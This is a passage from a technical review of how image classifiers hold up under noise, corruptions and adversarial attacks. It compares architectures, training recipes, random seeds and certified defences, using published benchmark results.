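The loss of stability appears only in the average top-5 distance, and it comes mostly from shifting, tilting, rotating and resizing the picture, not from noise. With batch normalisation, the top answer flipped slightly less often on average. It flipped clearly less often under noise (for Gaussian noise, a flip rate of 67 with batch normalisation against 75 without), so the two effects are not opposite for pixel noise.

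Galloway and colleagues found the same reversal between small images and ImageNet. They tested pretrained VGGs under Gaussian noise and counted an answer as correct if the right label was among the model's top five guesses. Batch normalisation raised accuracy from 64.9% to 68.8% for VGG-19 and from 60.7% to 65.4% for VGG-16, but changed it by less than a percentage point for two shallower VGGs. Under adversarial attacks, it lowered accuracy for all four by 8.5 to 11 points.

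ResNets on ImageNet behave more like the small-image networks. Benz and colleagues' ResNet-50 averaged 43.6% accuracy on ImageNet-C with group normalisation and 40.2% with batch normalisation. Schneider and colleagues' Fixup version had an mCE of 72.0, against 76.7 for the standard network, but this comparison is weaker because they trained the Fixup network themselves and used a pretrained standard network. Vasconcelos and colleagues got a larger improvement under noise just by training an ordinary ResNet-50 for longer.

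It is unclear why batch normalisation helps VGG on ImageNet but hurts it on CIFAR-10. Each ImageNet result comes from a single trained VGG network, whereas the CIFAR-10 results are averages over several. Even so, the ImageNet gains are unlikely to be due to chance, because they appear under all three noise types in one study and under a separate noise test in another.

### Depth within one family

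ResNets with 50, 101 and 152 layers all use the bottleneck block, so comparing them avoids the change of block that complicates Cheng and Hu's depth threshold. The table gives mCE scores from Schneider and colleagues. They trained all the networks in the first two columns for 100 epochs with the same settings, so those columns are a controlled test of depth.

| Layers | Group normalisation | Fixup | Batch normalisation | Batch normalisation, re-estimated |
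|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 72.4 | 72.0 | 76.7 | 62.2 |
| 101 | 67.6 | 68.2 | 69.0 | 59.1 |
| 152 | 65.4 | 67.6 | 69.3 | 58.0 |

Going from 50 to 101 layers helps in every column. The next 51 layers help less, and with ordinary batch normalisation not at all.

Deeper ResNets are also more accurate on clean images, but results from a second set of ResNets, first trained without labels and then fine-tuned on ImageNet, suggest that this explains only part of their gain on corrupted images. Between 50 and 152 layers, clean accuracy rose from 75.6% to 78.6%, while mCE fell from 72.4 to 63.7. Since AlexNet's average error is about 79%, that fall amounts to roughly 7 points of accuracy on corrupted images, more than twice the gain on clean ones. These scores average over all 15 corruptions, so the benefit under noise alone may be larger or smaller. They do show that the limit ε + hDW, which rises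 with depth, poorly predicts how trained networks behave.

Benz and colleagues tested ResNets with 20 and 56 layers on CIFAR-10, both built from the basic block. Average accuracy on corrupted images was 68.2% with 20 layers and 70.7% with 56. A threshold between 34 and 50 layers should have produced a larger gain, at least if it applied to photographs as well as digits.

The results for VGG are less consistent. The next table shows what Galloway and colleagues found for VGGs with batch normalisation under Gaussian noise. The ImageNet figures are again based on the top five answers.

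| Layers | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, noise | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 90.5 | 77 | – | – |
| 11 | 91.2 | 79 | 89.8 | 50.0 |
| 13 | 93.0 | 67 | 90.4 | 52.1 |
| 16 | 92.8 | 66 | 91.5 | 65.4 |
| 19 | 92.7 | 68 | 91.8 | 68.8 |

On CIFAR-10, accuracy under noise drops by 12 points between 11 and 13 layers, then stays level. On ImageNet, it rises with each increase in depth, by far the most between 13 and 16 layers. The position of the added layers may matter as much as their number. VGG-13 has one more convolution than VGG-11 in each of the first two groups, where the feature maps have the highest resolution, while VGG-16 and VGG-19 add theirs to the last three groups. On both datasets, the layers added to the last groups improved accuracy more, or reduced it less, than those added to the first two. These networks were not designed to test the effect of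 position, and a proper test would add the same number of layers to the early groups of one VGG and the late groups of another.

Batch normalisation may also change how depth affects robustness. Galloway and colleagues trained fully connected networks on MNIST, with 384 units per layer and up to 60 layers. Without batch normalisation, deeper networks withstood noise and attacks better. When the networks used batch normalisation, their robustness depended on the training batch size, and the deepest ones failed to train.

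## How much of the difference comes from training

A modern training recipe lowers ResNet-50's mCE on ImageNet-C by about 10 points, twice the gap between ResNet-50 and a VGG-19 with batch normalisation. Pretraining on more photographs can help even more. Networks of different designs usually also differ in their augmentation (random changes to the training images), pretraining data, training time and random seed, and sometimes in the constants that scale their input. Any of these differences can change which network looks more robust.

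### One architecture, several recipes

*Suppress and Diversify* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives scores for ResNet-50 trained in several ways. AlexNet scores 100, and lower is better.

| Training of ResNet-50 | Clean accuracy (%) | mCE |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.7 | 76.7 |
| Label smoothing | 76.6 | 75.2 |
| AugMix | 76.2 | 72.8 |
| Mixup | 76.7 | 71.7 |
| TrivialAugment | 76.7 | 70.3 |
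| Modern recipe | 80.7 | 66.5 |

Label smoothing trains a network to be slightly less than fully confident. AugMix blends several distorted copies of an image, Mixup blends two different images and their labels, and TrivialAugment applies one random distortion to each image. The modern recipe combines stronger augmentation with better optimisation.

VGG-19 with batch normalisation has an mCE of 81.6, and switching from it to ResNet-50 lowers mCE by 4.9 points. Adding Mixup to ResNet-50 lowers it by 5.0 points. The modern recipe lowers it by 10.2 points, close to the 12.2-point difference between ResNet-50 and the original VGG-19.

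Better training recipes do not help every architecture equally. The modern recipe barely changed MobileNetV2's mCE, from 86.2 to 86.1. ResNet-50 leads MobileNetV2 by 9.5 points with standard training and by 19.6 with the modern recipe, and neither gap is a better measure of the effect of architecture than the other.

MobileNetV2 might have gained so little because it is a small network, but a different change helped it despite its size. The method in *Suppress and Diversify* changes the stem during the first five epochs. It looks for a set of filters that respond similarly to clean and corrupted images, keeps the steadier half, and replaces the rest with shuffled and flipped copies. Adding this method to the modern recipe lowered MobileNetV2's mCE from 86.1 to 78.5.

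Training had already made a large difference to EfficientNet in 2019. *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* introduced AdvProp, which adds adversarial perturbations to some training images and keeps separate batch normalisation statistics for them. AdvProp lowered EfficientNet-B7's mCE from 59.4 to 52.9, a slightly larger reduction than came from scaling the network up from B1 to B7.

### Training on the damage itself

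A network can also be trained on the corruption it will face. *Your Attention Matters* (Tamayo-Rousseau, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested this with vision transformers on CIFAR-10. These networks use attention, a step that updates each image patch with a weighted mix of all the patches, and the study compared five ways of computing the weights. After training on clear images, the five versions scored between 61.5% and 68.0% on foggy ones. Training the standard version on foggy images raised its score on them from 67.0% to 81.5%, a gain more than twice the spread between the five versions. It also lowered accuracy on clear images from 88.6% to 81.0%.

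The study uses fog because the five designs hardly differed in early tests with Gaussian noise. One design, linear attention, scored 1.0% after training on fog, far below chance, so that run is weak evidence of how well the design handles fog. Tamayo-Rousseau and colleagues attribute the failure to unstable gradients.

Noise inside the network is a weaker substitute. In *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) trained a small convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale pictures of clothing. They added noise to the output of its second convolutional layer, then retrained the later layers on clean pictures. Independent noise helped a little against Gaussian noise, impulse noise and snow, and hardly at all against other corruptions. Under severe motion blur, accuracy was 64% with noise shaped to imitate the layer's response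 to that blur, 29% with independent noise and 30% with none. But noise shaped for one natural corruption seldom helped against another.

A ranking of networks on a given corruption is hard to interpret if only some of them were trained on similar corruptions. Even training every network on the same corruptions can change their order, as when ResNet-50 fell behind AlexNet in Dai and Berleant's tests.

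### Clean accuracy and pretraining

Liu, Dong and colleagues tested 55 ImageNet models in *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) and found that the models' results on ImageNet-C closely follow their clean accuracy. The table shows some of these models, with scores converted to mCE. "Larger set" means pretraining on ImageNet-21K, which has 14 million images. ConvNeXt is a convolutional network from 2022 that borrows many design choices from transformers.

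| Network | Training | Clean accuracy (%) | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | ImageNet | 72.2 | 88.9 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 75.9 | 76.7 |
| ResNet-152 | ImageNet | 78.2 | 69.3 |
| WideResNet-50 | ImageNet | 81.5 | 59.6 |
| ViT-B (transformer) | ImageNet | 75.8 | 65.7 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet, self-supervised first | 83.6 | 50.6 |
| ViT-B | Larger set | 84.6 | 42.5 |
| ViT-L (larger transformer) | ImageNet | 75.2 | 64.6 |
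| ViT-L | Larger set | 85.8 | 34.7 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 84.3 | 44.6 |
| ConvNeXt-L | Larger set | 86.6 | 36.3 |

Among the first four networks, mCE falls steadily as clean accuracy rises. ViT-B is an exception because it is as accurate as ResNet-50 on clean images, but its mCE is 11 points lower.

Clean accuracy also explains only part of a training recipe's effect on corrupted images. The modern recipe improved mCE by 10.2 points, which corresponds to about 8 points of accuracy on corrupted images, while clean accuracy rose by 5 points. TrivialAugment raised accuracy by about 5 points on corrupted images and only 1 point on clean ones. Relative mCE removes clean error, so it would still include most of TrivialAugment's benefit, which a reader could mistake for a benefit of the architecture.

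WideResNet-50 has an mCE of 59.6 in this benchmark and 71.7 in *Suppress and Diversify*, where its clean accuracy is also 3.2 points lower. A newer training recipe probably explains the better results in this benchmark. The 12.1-point difference in mCE is almost exactly the same as the gap between VGG-19 and ResNet-50.

Pretraining reverses one ranking. Trained only on ImageNet, ConvNeXt-L beats ViT-L by 20 points, but after pretraining on the larger set, ViT-L leads by 1.6. The extra photographs may not account for all of the improvement, because much of it is possible without them. ViT-B gained 15 points from self-supervised training on ImageNet itself, in which it learned to fill in hidden parts of images before it saw any labels, compared with 23 points from the larger set. ViT-B's ordinary score probably reflects a poor training recipe for transformers more than the design.

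### Early layers that lose their robustness

During training, a network's early layers can become less robust while the network as a whole becomes more accurate, according to *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a second paper from the same group as *Suppress and Diversify*. The paper compared a ResNet-18's internal features for clean and corrupted versions of the same images at different points in training. In the early layers, the two sets of features became less alike as training went on, especially under heavy corruption. In deeper layers, their similarity went up and down without a clear trend.

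To find out whether this mattered, they took the early layers' weights from an early, a middle or a late point in training, froze them, and retrained the deeper layers. When they perturbed the input, the network's error rose more steeply with later weights than with early ones, even though the deeper layers had a chance to adapt.

Two training methods build on this finding. The first freezes the early layers after a few epochs and keeps training the rest of the network. The second saves a copy of the early layers' weights, trains the whole network as usual for a while, then restores the copy and lets those layers change only very slowly. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet for 90 epochs, average accuracy on ImageNet-C was as follows:

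| Training of ResNet-50 | Accuracy on ImageNet-C (%) |
|---|---|
| Standard | 39.2 |
| Early layers frozen | 42.5 |
| Early layers restored to earlier weights | 43.1 |
| Restored, with stronger augmentation | 46.5 |

The architecture is the same in every row. The gain from 39.2% to 43.1% corresponds to a reduction of about 5 mCE points, the same as switching from a batch-normalised VGG-19 to ResNet-50.

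Yang and colleagues tried freezing the early layers of ResNet-18 at points from epoch 0 to epoch 40. Every choice beat standard training, and earlier freezing was slightly better. In their published algorithm, layers frozen at epoch 0 keep their random starting weights. If the experiment followed that algorithm, untrained early layers can be more robust than fully trained ones, and training would mainly remove robustness that random filters already have.

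The methods often reduce accuracy on clean images. Combined with AutoAugment, CutMix, label smoothing or dropout, they lowered ResNet-50's clean accuracy by 1.9 to 2.6 points. They also help some designs far more than others. On a 100-class version of ImageNet, restoring the early weights lowered average mCE by 11.5 points for WideResNet-50 but by only 1.3 for MobileViT-S, a small hybrid of convolutions and attention. This widened WideResNet-50's lead from 1.8 points to 12.0.

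Early layers can lose robustness as training continues, which complicates any comparison that stops training at a fixed accuracy, as Cheng and Hu's digit study did. A network that learns slowly needs more updates to reach the target, so its early layers have more time to lose robustness. Experimenters could then attribute its worse performance under noise to its skip connections or depth when the longer training was the cause. Cheng and Hu's rapidly falling learning rate probably kept this effect small, and nobody has shown that it occurs on digits.

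Stopping every network after the same number of epochs would not solve the problem, because the networks would then differ in clean accuracy. Testing each one after every epoch and plotting its accuracy under noise against its clean accuracy would be more informative. Stopping early does not always help, since Vasconcelos and colleagues' ResNet-50 did much better under noise after longer training. The deeper layers can evidently gain more than the early layers lose.

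### The same recipe with another seed

Training with the same recipe but different random seeds produces different networks. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports pairs of seeds whose test accuracies differ by more than a point. The average accuracy was 94.42%, and the best runs passed 95%. Much of this variation is luck with the particular test images, since it is about as large as independent errors would produce. On ImageNet, *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* (2021) found differences of about half a point among 50 seeds, even though all the runs started from the same pretrained weights except in the last layer.

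Corruption can make the differences much larger. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) describes 50 ResNet-50s that differ only in their random seed. The corruptions below are at the highest ImageNet-C severity.

| Test images | Mean accuracy (%) | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 75.9 | 0.1 |
| Brightness | 60.7 | 0.3 |
| Pixelation | 19.7 | 2.4 |
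| Motion blur | 10.0 | 0.7 |
| Contrast | 9.1 | 0.8 |

The networks trained from different seeds differed in how well they handled pixelation. The spread in their accuracy is too large to be explained by the choice of test images, because with 50,000 images the standard error of an accuracy near 20% is only about 0.2 points. Clean accuracy did not reliably predict which networks would do well.

With a standard deviation of 2.4 points under pixelation, two single runs could easily differ by up to about 6.7 points because of the seed alone. The table doesn't cover pixel noise, where the spread could be smaller or larger. An mCE should vary less, because it averages 15 corruptions and a seed that did well on one did not reliably do well on others. The 12-point gap between VGG-19 and ResNet-50 is therefore unlikely to be luck. A gap of two or three points on a single corruption, with one trained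 copy of each network, is much weaker evidence that the architectures differ.

### Transformers against convolutional networks

In 2021, several papers reported that vision transformers were much more robust than convolutional networks. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, replied that the comparisons were unfair because ResNet-50 has about 25 million parameters and the transformer had about 86 million. The models also differed in training data, number of epochs and augmentation.

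The study compared ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, a transformer with about 22 million parameters, and trained both for 100 epochs. Its corruption scores appear to be plain average error rates, not divided by AlexNet's errors, so they are not comparable with the mCEs above.

| Network | Recipe | Clean accuracy (%) | Error on ImageNet-C (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Usual for ResNets | 76.9 | 57.9 |
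| ResNet-50 | Same as DeiT-S | 76.3 | 55.6 |
| ResNet-50 | Best of those tried | 75.7 | 52.3 |
| DeiT-S | Its own | 76.8 | 48.0 |

In experiments by Bai and colleagues, the best training recipe removed 5.6 of the 9.9 points between the two networks on corrupted images, and the other 4.3 points remained under every recipe they tried. Training therefore seems to account for more than half of the gap, and architecture probably explains part of it. Bai and colleagues concluded instead that training recipes have only subtle effects on corrupted images and that attention is the key to the transformer's lead.

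*Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2022) used the same 300-epoch training recipe for every network and found that a convolutional network could match a transformer on ImageNet-C without using attention. ResNet-50 had an error of 51.2, and the transformer DeiT-S had 42.8. Replacing ResNet-50's blocks with wider inverted ones, similar to EfficientNet's, reduced its error to 47.7. Also replacing its stem with one that cuts the image into 16×16 patches, as a transformer does, reduced the error to 42.5.

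The new stem also lowered clean accuracy from 80.0% to 77.9%, so better general accuracy can't explain why it helped. Patch size mattered, since 4×4 patches made the error slightly worse (48.8). These results support large stem filters more firmly than Kim and colleagues' ranking of pretrained models does, because the training recipe and computation stayed nearly constant. The result for inverted blocks also makes it less likely that EfficientNet's block is inherently fragile, at least on photographs.

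Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2022), in *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*, object to training both families with the same recipe, because a recipe that suits one can handicap the other. For example, DeiT-S reached 76.8% clean accuracy in Bai and colleagues' 100-epoch version and 79.9% with its usual 300 epochs. Pinto and colleagues compared models pretrained on the same large dataset, with each family keeping its own recipe, and found neither transformers nor recent convolutional networks clearly better. They tested on sketches, artworks and unusual photographs, not pixel noise.

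Training every architecture with the same recipe isolates the architecture's effect under that recipe. When each architecture has its own recipe, the comparison is between the best networks a user can actually get, but it doesn't show why one is better.

Liu, Dong and colleagues also compared networks that were each trained with their own recipe. Among those trained only on ImageNet and without a self-supervised stage, ConvNeXt-L had the lowest mCE, 44.6, and the best transformer, T2T-24, had 48.0. But ConvNeXt-L is three times as large as T2T-24. ConvNeXt-S, which is slightly smaller than T2T-24, scored 49.5, so convolutional networks and transformers of similar size perform about equally well.

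*CNS-Bench* compares classifiers of about the same size trained on the same data. Its test images come from an image generator that gradually adds snow, fog or a style such as painting or cartoon. The scores count only the errors these changes add, scaled so that AlexNet scores 1, and lower is better.

| Network | Type | Relative error |
|---|---|---|
| VMamba | Scans the patches in sequence | 0.574 |
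| DeiT-3 | Transformer | 0.610 |
| ConvNeXt | Convolutional | 0.686 |
| ResNet-152 | Convolutional | 0.790 |
| ViT | Transformer | 0.926 |

DeiT-3 and ViT both use the ViT-B/16 architecture here but differ in their training recipe. DeiT-3 ranks second and ViT last, with both convolutional networks between them. The gap between the two is 0.316, nearly as large as the whole table's range of 0.352. Whether transformers appear more or less robust than convolutional networks therefore depends on which of these two models is tested.

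The ranking also changes with the strength of some shifts. When images gradually took on a painting style, ViT lost the least accuracy at low strength but did worse than the others at high strength. Under the cartoon style, the order stayed the same at every strength. Liu, Dong and colleagues found similarly stable orders across the five severity levels of ImageNet-C. Whether accuracy curves cross, as EfficientNet-B1's and ResNet-50's do on speckled digits, therefore depends on the networks and the kind of damage.

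## Random pixel changes and attacks that choose their pixels

A degradation curve under random damage gives only an upper limit on a network's accuracy against an attacker, because the attacker can always choose pixels at random too. Accuracy against an attacker can be far below this limit. On MNIST, one ordinary convolutional network keeps 91% accuracy when random noise may change up to 12 pixels, but only 19% when an attack chooses the pixels.

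### The digit study's comparison with attacks

Cheng and Hu compared ResNet-50's accuracy under three of their rules with published results for three attacks on another network. They compared 40 steps of their noise with the Pointwise attack and 200 steps with Boundary and DeepFool because, by their account, Pointwise typically alters about 40 pixels and the other two at least 200. ResNet-50 kept 81.6% to 87.9% accuracy after 40 steps, while the other network kept 91.0% under Pointwise. After 200 steps, ResNet-50 kept 39.7% to 51.3%, while the other network kept 21.0% under Boundary and 13.0% under DeepFool. Cheng and Hu concluded that their noise resembles Pointwise, the weakest of the three attacks.

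The DeepFool attack uses the network's gradients, which show how each score responds to each pixel, to move the image towards the nearest wrong answer. The Boundary attack, which needs only the network's answers, starts from an image that the network gets wrong and moves it towards the original for as long as the answer stays wrong. Pointwise adds salt-and-pepper noise until the network fails, then goes through the changed pixels one by one, restoring each to its original value only if the answer stays wrong.

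The attack results come from *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (Schott, Rauber and colleagues, 2018), which limits attacks to a Euclidean distance of 1.5 from the original image, with black at 0 and white at 1. Turning n black pixels white moves an image by √n, so an attack can fully invert only two pixels, but it can instead change hundreds of pixels slightly. Forty white specks move a digit by 6.3, and 200 move it by 14.1. The Boundary attack did more harm than 200 random steps while moving the image about a tenth as far.

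The distance limit also makes Pointwise look weak. Pointwise is designed to change as few pixels as possible. Its median altered image lies 3.4 from the original, well past the limit, so most digits count as safe. When Schott and colleagues instead limited the number of changed pixels to 12, the attack cut the network's accuracy to 19%.

The networks also differ, and Cheng and Hu did not run any of the attacks on ResNet-50. Their DeepFool figure is doubtful too, because Schott and colleagues give 18% for DeepFool and 13% for a different gradient-based attack. Cheng and Hu may have copied the wrong row or used another version of the paper.

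A fairer comparison applies both kinds of change to the same network. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2022) did this in *What Do Adversarially trained Neural Networks Focus*, using a ResNet-20 trained on adversarial perturbations of CIFAR-10 images. Its accuracy was 76.7% on clean images, 71.2% under Gaussian noise and 43.1% under PGD, an attack that takes repeated small gradient steps, with a stated limit of 8/255 per pixel. Although the network was trained to resist attacks, PGD lowered its accuracy by 33.6 points, compared with 5.5 for Gaussian noise.

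Smoothing helped little because the attack's changes were mostly gradual variations in brightness, which a smoothing filter leaves in place. When Huang and colleagues kept only the lowest quarter of each image's frequencies, accuracy under PGD rose from 43.1% to 46.1%. Large stem filters and average pooling remove much independent pixel noise, but they may therefore offer little protection from an attack like this.

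### How many pixels an attacker needs

Schott and colleagues also measured how many pixels must change before a classifier fails. Each median below is the number of changed pixels at which the classifier fails on half the digits, and each accuracy is for at most 12 changed pixels.

| Classifier | Random noise: median | Random noise: accuracy (%) | Pointwise: median | Pointwise: accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
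| Convolutional network | 44 | 91 | 9 | 19 |
| Same, with pixels rounded to black or white | 44 | 88 | 11 | 39 |
| Nearest neighbour | 161 | 88 | 10 | 34 |
| Adversarially trained network | 13.5 | 56 | 4 | 0 |
| Analysis by synthesis | 182.5 | 95 | 22 | 78 |
| Same, with pixels rounded | 158.5 | 96 | 36.5 | 82 |

The nearest-neighbour classifier returns the label of the most similar training digit. Analysis by synthesis, which Schott and colleagues introduced, learns a separate model of how each digit looks and picks the digit whose model best fits the image.

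Nearest neighbour tolerates almost four times as much random noise as the convolutional network, but an attacker who chooses the pixels needs to change only one more to defeat it than to defeat the network. The two synthesis classifiers rank in opposite orders under random noise and under attack. If these classifiers were competing architectures, a degradation curve from random noise would correctly identify the one most vulnerable to attack but would be little help in ranking the others.

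The convolutional network's figure of 44 pixels is lower than the 142 random inversions that halve ResNet-50's accuracy, probably because the test tries many noise patterns on each digit and records the smallest change that causes an error. Random noise becomes an attack if the attacker can keep trying. If 1% of noise patterns make the network misclassify a digit, the digit has only a 37% chance of surviving 100 independent attempts.

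Single-pixel attacks rarely work on digits but can work much more often on photographs. In *On Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, Ben Daya, Shafiee and colleagues used an evolutionary search to find the most damaging pixel. The attack succeeded on at most 3.5% of MNIST digits for any network, but on up to about 48% of CIFAR-10 photographs. MNIST and CIFAR-10 images have similar numbers of pixels, so image size can't explain the difference.

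### The √d gap

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, explain why random noise is so much weaker than a chosen change of the same length. An image can be treated as a point in a space with d dimensions, one per pixel value. The decision boundary separates points that the classifier labels differently. If the boundary is flat and lies at distance r from the image, an attacker who moves straight towards it needs a change of length r.

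Random noise moves in some other direction, v. If v has length 1 and n is the direction straight towards the boundary, a step of length t covers only t · |v·n| of the distance. The squares of v's d components add up to 1 and no direction is favoured, so (v·n)² averages 1/d. A typical random change must then have a length of about

√d · r

For a 28×28 digit, √d is 28. For a colour photograph 224 pixels on a side, it is about 388.

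Fawzi and colleagues also consider an attacker who can combine only m randomly chosen directions. To fool the classifier, the attacker then needs a change of length about √(d/m) · r. If m is 1% of d, this is only ten times the length of the shortest change that works, and the change may still be invisible in a photograph. In one demonstration, they fooled a network by adding faint copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" to a picture.

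The result extends to curved boundaries if they are flat enough. Fawzi and colleagues measure curvature by the largest ball that touches the boundary without crossing it. Its radius must be at least about 5d/m times r, and larger still when m is small. They couldn't measure this radius in real networks, so they tested the predicted length of the change. With m at 1% of d, the change needed was on average 1.05 times the predicted length for a small network on MNIST and 1.04 times for VGG-19 on ImageNet. These tests support the formula for partly random changes, but they don't include the fully random case, m = 1, where the flatness condition is strictest.

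Unlike changes in a random direction, white specks on a digit can have effects that add up, which brings the damage closer to the worst case. The gap on Schott and colleagues' digits was smaller than 28 even for Gaussian noise. Their convolutional network failed at a median distance of 5.2 under this noise and 1.1 under the best attack, a ratio of about 5. Repeated noise samples probably account for some of the shortfall. Clipping the noise at black and white would also contribute, since a black pixel could then only become brighter.

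### From errors in noise to the nearest error

If the boundary is flat, the error rate under noise reveals how far away it is. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value of one image. If a share μ of the noisy copies gets a wrong answer, the nearest error lies at distance

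−σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ⁻¹(μ) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share μ of the area to its left. The formula assumes that the errors fill everything beyond one flat boundary and that the noise does not change the true label.

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so with noise of σ = 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, a typical noisy copy lies 0.1 · √3,072 = 5.54 from the original. The 1% row is Ford and colleagues' example, and the other rows follow from the same formula.

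| Noisy copies misclassified | Distance to the nearest error | Times closer than a typical noisy copy |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.13 | 43 |
| 1% | 0.23 | 24 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.37 | 15 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.48 | 12 |

Cutting the error rate from one in a hundred to one in a million only about doubles how far an attacker must move an image to cause an error. On a degradation curve, that improvement would appear as a rise in accuracy from 99% to nearly 100%.

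To test the formula, Ford and colleagues found the noise level that gave each image a 1% error rate, then used PGD to search for the nearest error. For most images from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the distance to that error was close to the prediction, but the prediction can be well off for a single image. For a picture of a panda, the formula predicted the nearest "miniature poodle" error at a distance of 0.246. One attack found such an error at 0.189, and another found a different wrong answer at 0.024.

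A weaker result holds without any assumption about the network's boundary. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, if the network misclassifies a share μ of noisy copies, then at least half of the noisy copies lie within a distance of −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error. This bound applies to attacks on already noisy images, so it doesn't show how close the clean image is to an error.

Ford and colleagues suggest using noise tests to screen defences against attacks. They tested several published defences that other researchers had already broken, and none improved accuracy under Gaussian noise, so a new defence that doesn't improve it either deserves suspicion.

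Digits are an exception. Schott and colleagues found that a well-known MNIST network trained against attacks keeps 88% accuracy when an attacker may change every pixel by up to 0.3, while their ordinary network falls to 0%. But when Ford and colleagues applied pepper noise, which turns pixels black, at a rate of 0.2, the attack-trained network scored 27.5% and an ordinary one 81.4%. The attack-trained network seems to have learned to round pixels towards black or white, which removes a change of 0.3 but not a complete inversion. So a digit classifier that does badly under pixel inversions may still be very robust to small changes.

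### Do the same architectures win?

In *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018), Su, Zhang and colleagues attacked 18 ImageNet networks and measured the smallest change that made each one return a randomly chosen wrong label. Networks from the same family were similarly robust despite large differences in size. Within the ResNet, Inception and DenseNet families, deeper networks were slightly more robust when the attack limited how much any single pixel could change, much as deeper ResNets do better on ImageNet-C.

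Between families, more accurate networks were often easier to attack. For the six networks with the best combinations of accuracy and robustness, the largest pixel change needed was roughly

0.062 + 0.029 · ln(1 − accuracy)

The formula gives 0.038 for AlexNet, 0.026 for VGG-19, 0.018 for a 152-layer ResNet and 0.011 for NASNet, the most accurate of the 18. Halving the error rate lowers the change needed by about 0.02.

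Su and colleagues conclude that accuracy trades off against robustness, but how they chose the six networks weakens this evidence. They fitted the line only to networks that no other network beat on both accuracy and robustness. Among such networks, the more accurate of any two must be less robust, because otherwise it would beat the other on both. The other 12 networks need not follow the line. A small MobileNet, for example, was less accurate than VGG-19 and also among the easiest to attack.

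AlexNet is the most robust network here and VGG-19 beats the ResNet, whereas under random noise on ImageNet, ResNet-50 is more accurate than VGG-19 and AlexNet is near the bottom. Part of this reversal occurs because Su and colleagues attacked only images that a network already classified correctly, which removes the penalty for low clean accuracy, much as relative mCE does.

VGG-19 ranks near the bottom under a different set of attacks. In *From Attack to Defense*, Juraev, Abuhamad and colleagues (2024) used three attacks that query a network without access to its weights. They measured noise as 1 minus the structural similarity between the original and altered images, so a higher number means the attacker had to change the image more.

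| Network | Parameters (millions) | SimBA | HopSkipJump | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 143.7 | 0.035 | 0.024 | 0.027 |
| ResNet-152 | 60.2 | 0.039 | 0.055 | 0.062 |
| Inception v3 | 27.2 | 0.038 | 0.058 | 0.071 |
| Xception | 22.9 | 0.050 | 0.083 | 0.088 |
| GoogLeNet | 6.6 | 0.045 | 0.081 | 0.088 |
| MobileNetV2 | 3.5 | 0.029 | 0.028 | 0.031 |
| ShuffleNetV2 | 2.3 | 0.021 | 0.015 | 0.017 |

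Parameter count does not predict robustness. GoogLeNet has less than a twentieth of VGG-19's parameters, yet the Boundary attack needs three times as much noise to fool it. Ben Daya and colleagues likewise found no clear link between robustness and parameter count or amount of computation. How networks rank in robustness also depends on the images. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two of the three attacks needed more noise for the lightweight networks than for the others.

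ResNet-152 is more robust than VGG-19 in this table but less robust in Su and colleagues' results. The attacks differ in the information they use, whether they target a particular wrong label and how the change is measured, and any of these differences could explain the reversal. Robustness to attacks, like robustness to noise, is therefore not a fixed property of an architecture.

Batch normalisation helped VGG-19 under random noise on ImageNet. However, *Impact of Architectural Modifications on Deep Learning Adversarial Robustness* (Juraev, Abuhamad and colleagues, 2024), a second study from the same group, found that it made VGG networks easier to attack. Across four depths, it raised attack success rates by 3.9 percentage points with a single gradient step, 0.6 with PGD and 1.8 with a stronger optimisation method. These differences are small, but they are in the same direction as the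 larger ones Galloway and colleagues found.

Model size matters more when the changes don't depend on the network. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 models on random colour changes, geometric masks, ImageNet-C and other altered images. They call these changes attacks, but this report uses the term corruptions. The share of originally correctly classified images that a model got wrong after they were altered fell by about 13 percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters. Larger models had usually trained on more images too, so size may not explain the whole drop.

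### Guarantees against a few changed pixels

A network that withstands one attack may still fail against a better one. Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, instead prove that no change to a limited number of pixels can alter a prediction. Their classifier keeps k randomly chosen pixels out of d, hides the rest and uses a network to label the result. It repeats this many times and returns the most common label. The network is trained on images with hidden pixels, which have a special code to distinguish them from black pixels.

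Suppose an attacker changes ρ pixels. If none of them is among the k that remain visible, the network receives exactly the same input as before and gives the same answer. The probability that at least one changed pixel is visible is

Δ = 1 − C(d − ρ, k) / C(d, k)

where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k pixels from d. The probability of any answer can therefore change by at most Δ. If the winning answer has a probability above 0.5 + Δ, it still has a majority after the attack, whichever pixels the attacker chose.

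On MNIST, Levine and Feizi kept 45 of the 784 pixels. Their formula then gives these requirements:

| Pixels changed | Δ | Share of votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 56% |
| 4 | 0.21 | 71% |
| 8 | 0.38 | 88% |
| 11 | 0.48 | 98% |
| 12 | 0.51 | Impossible |

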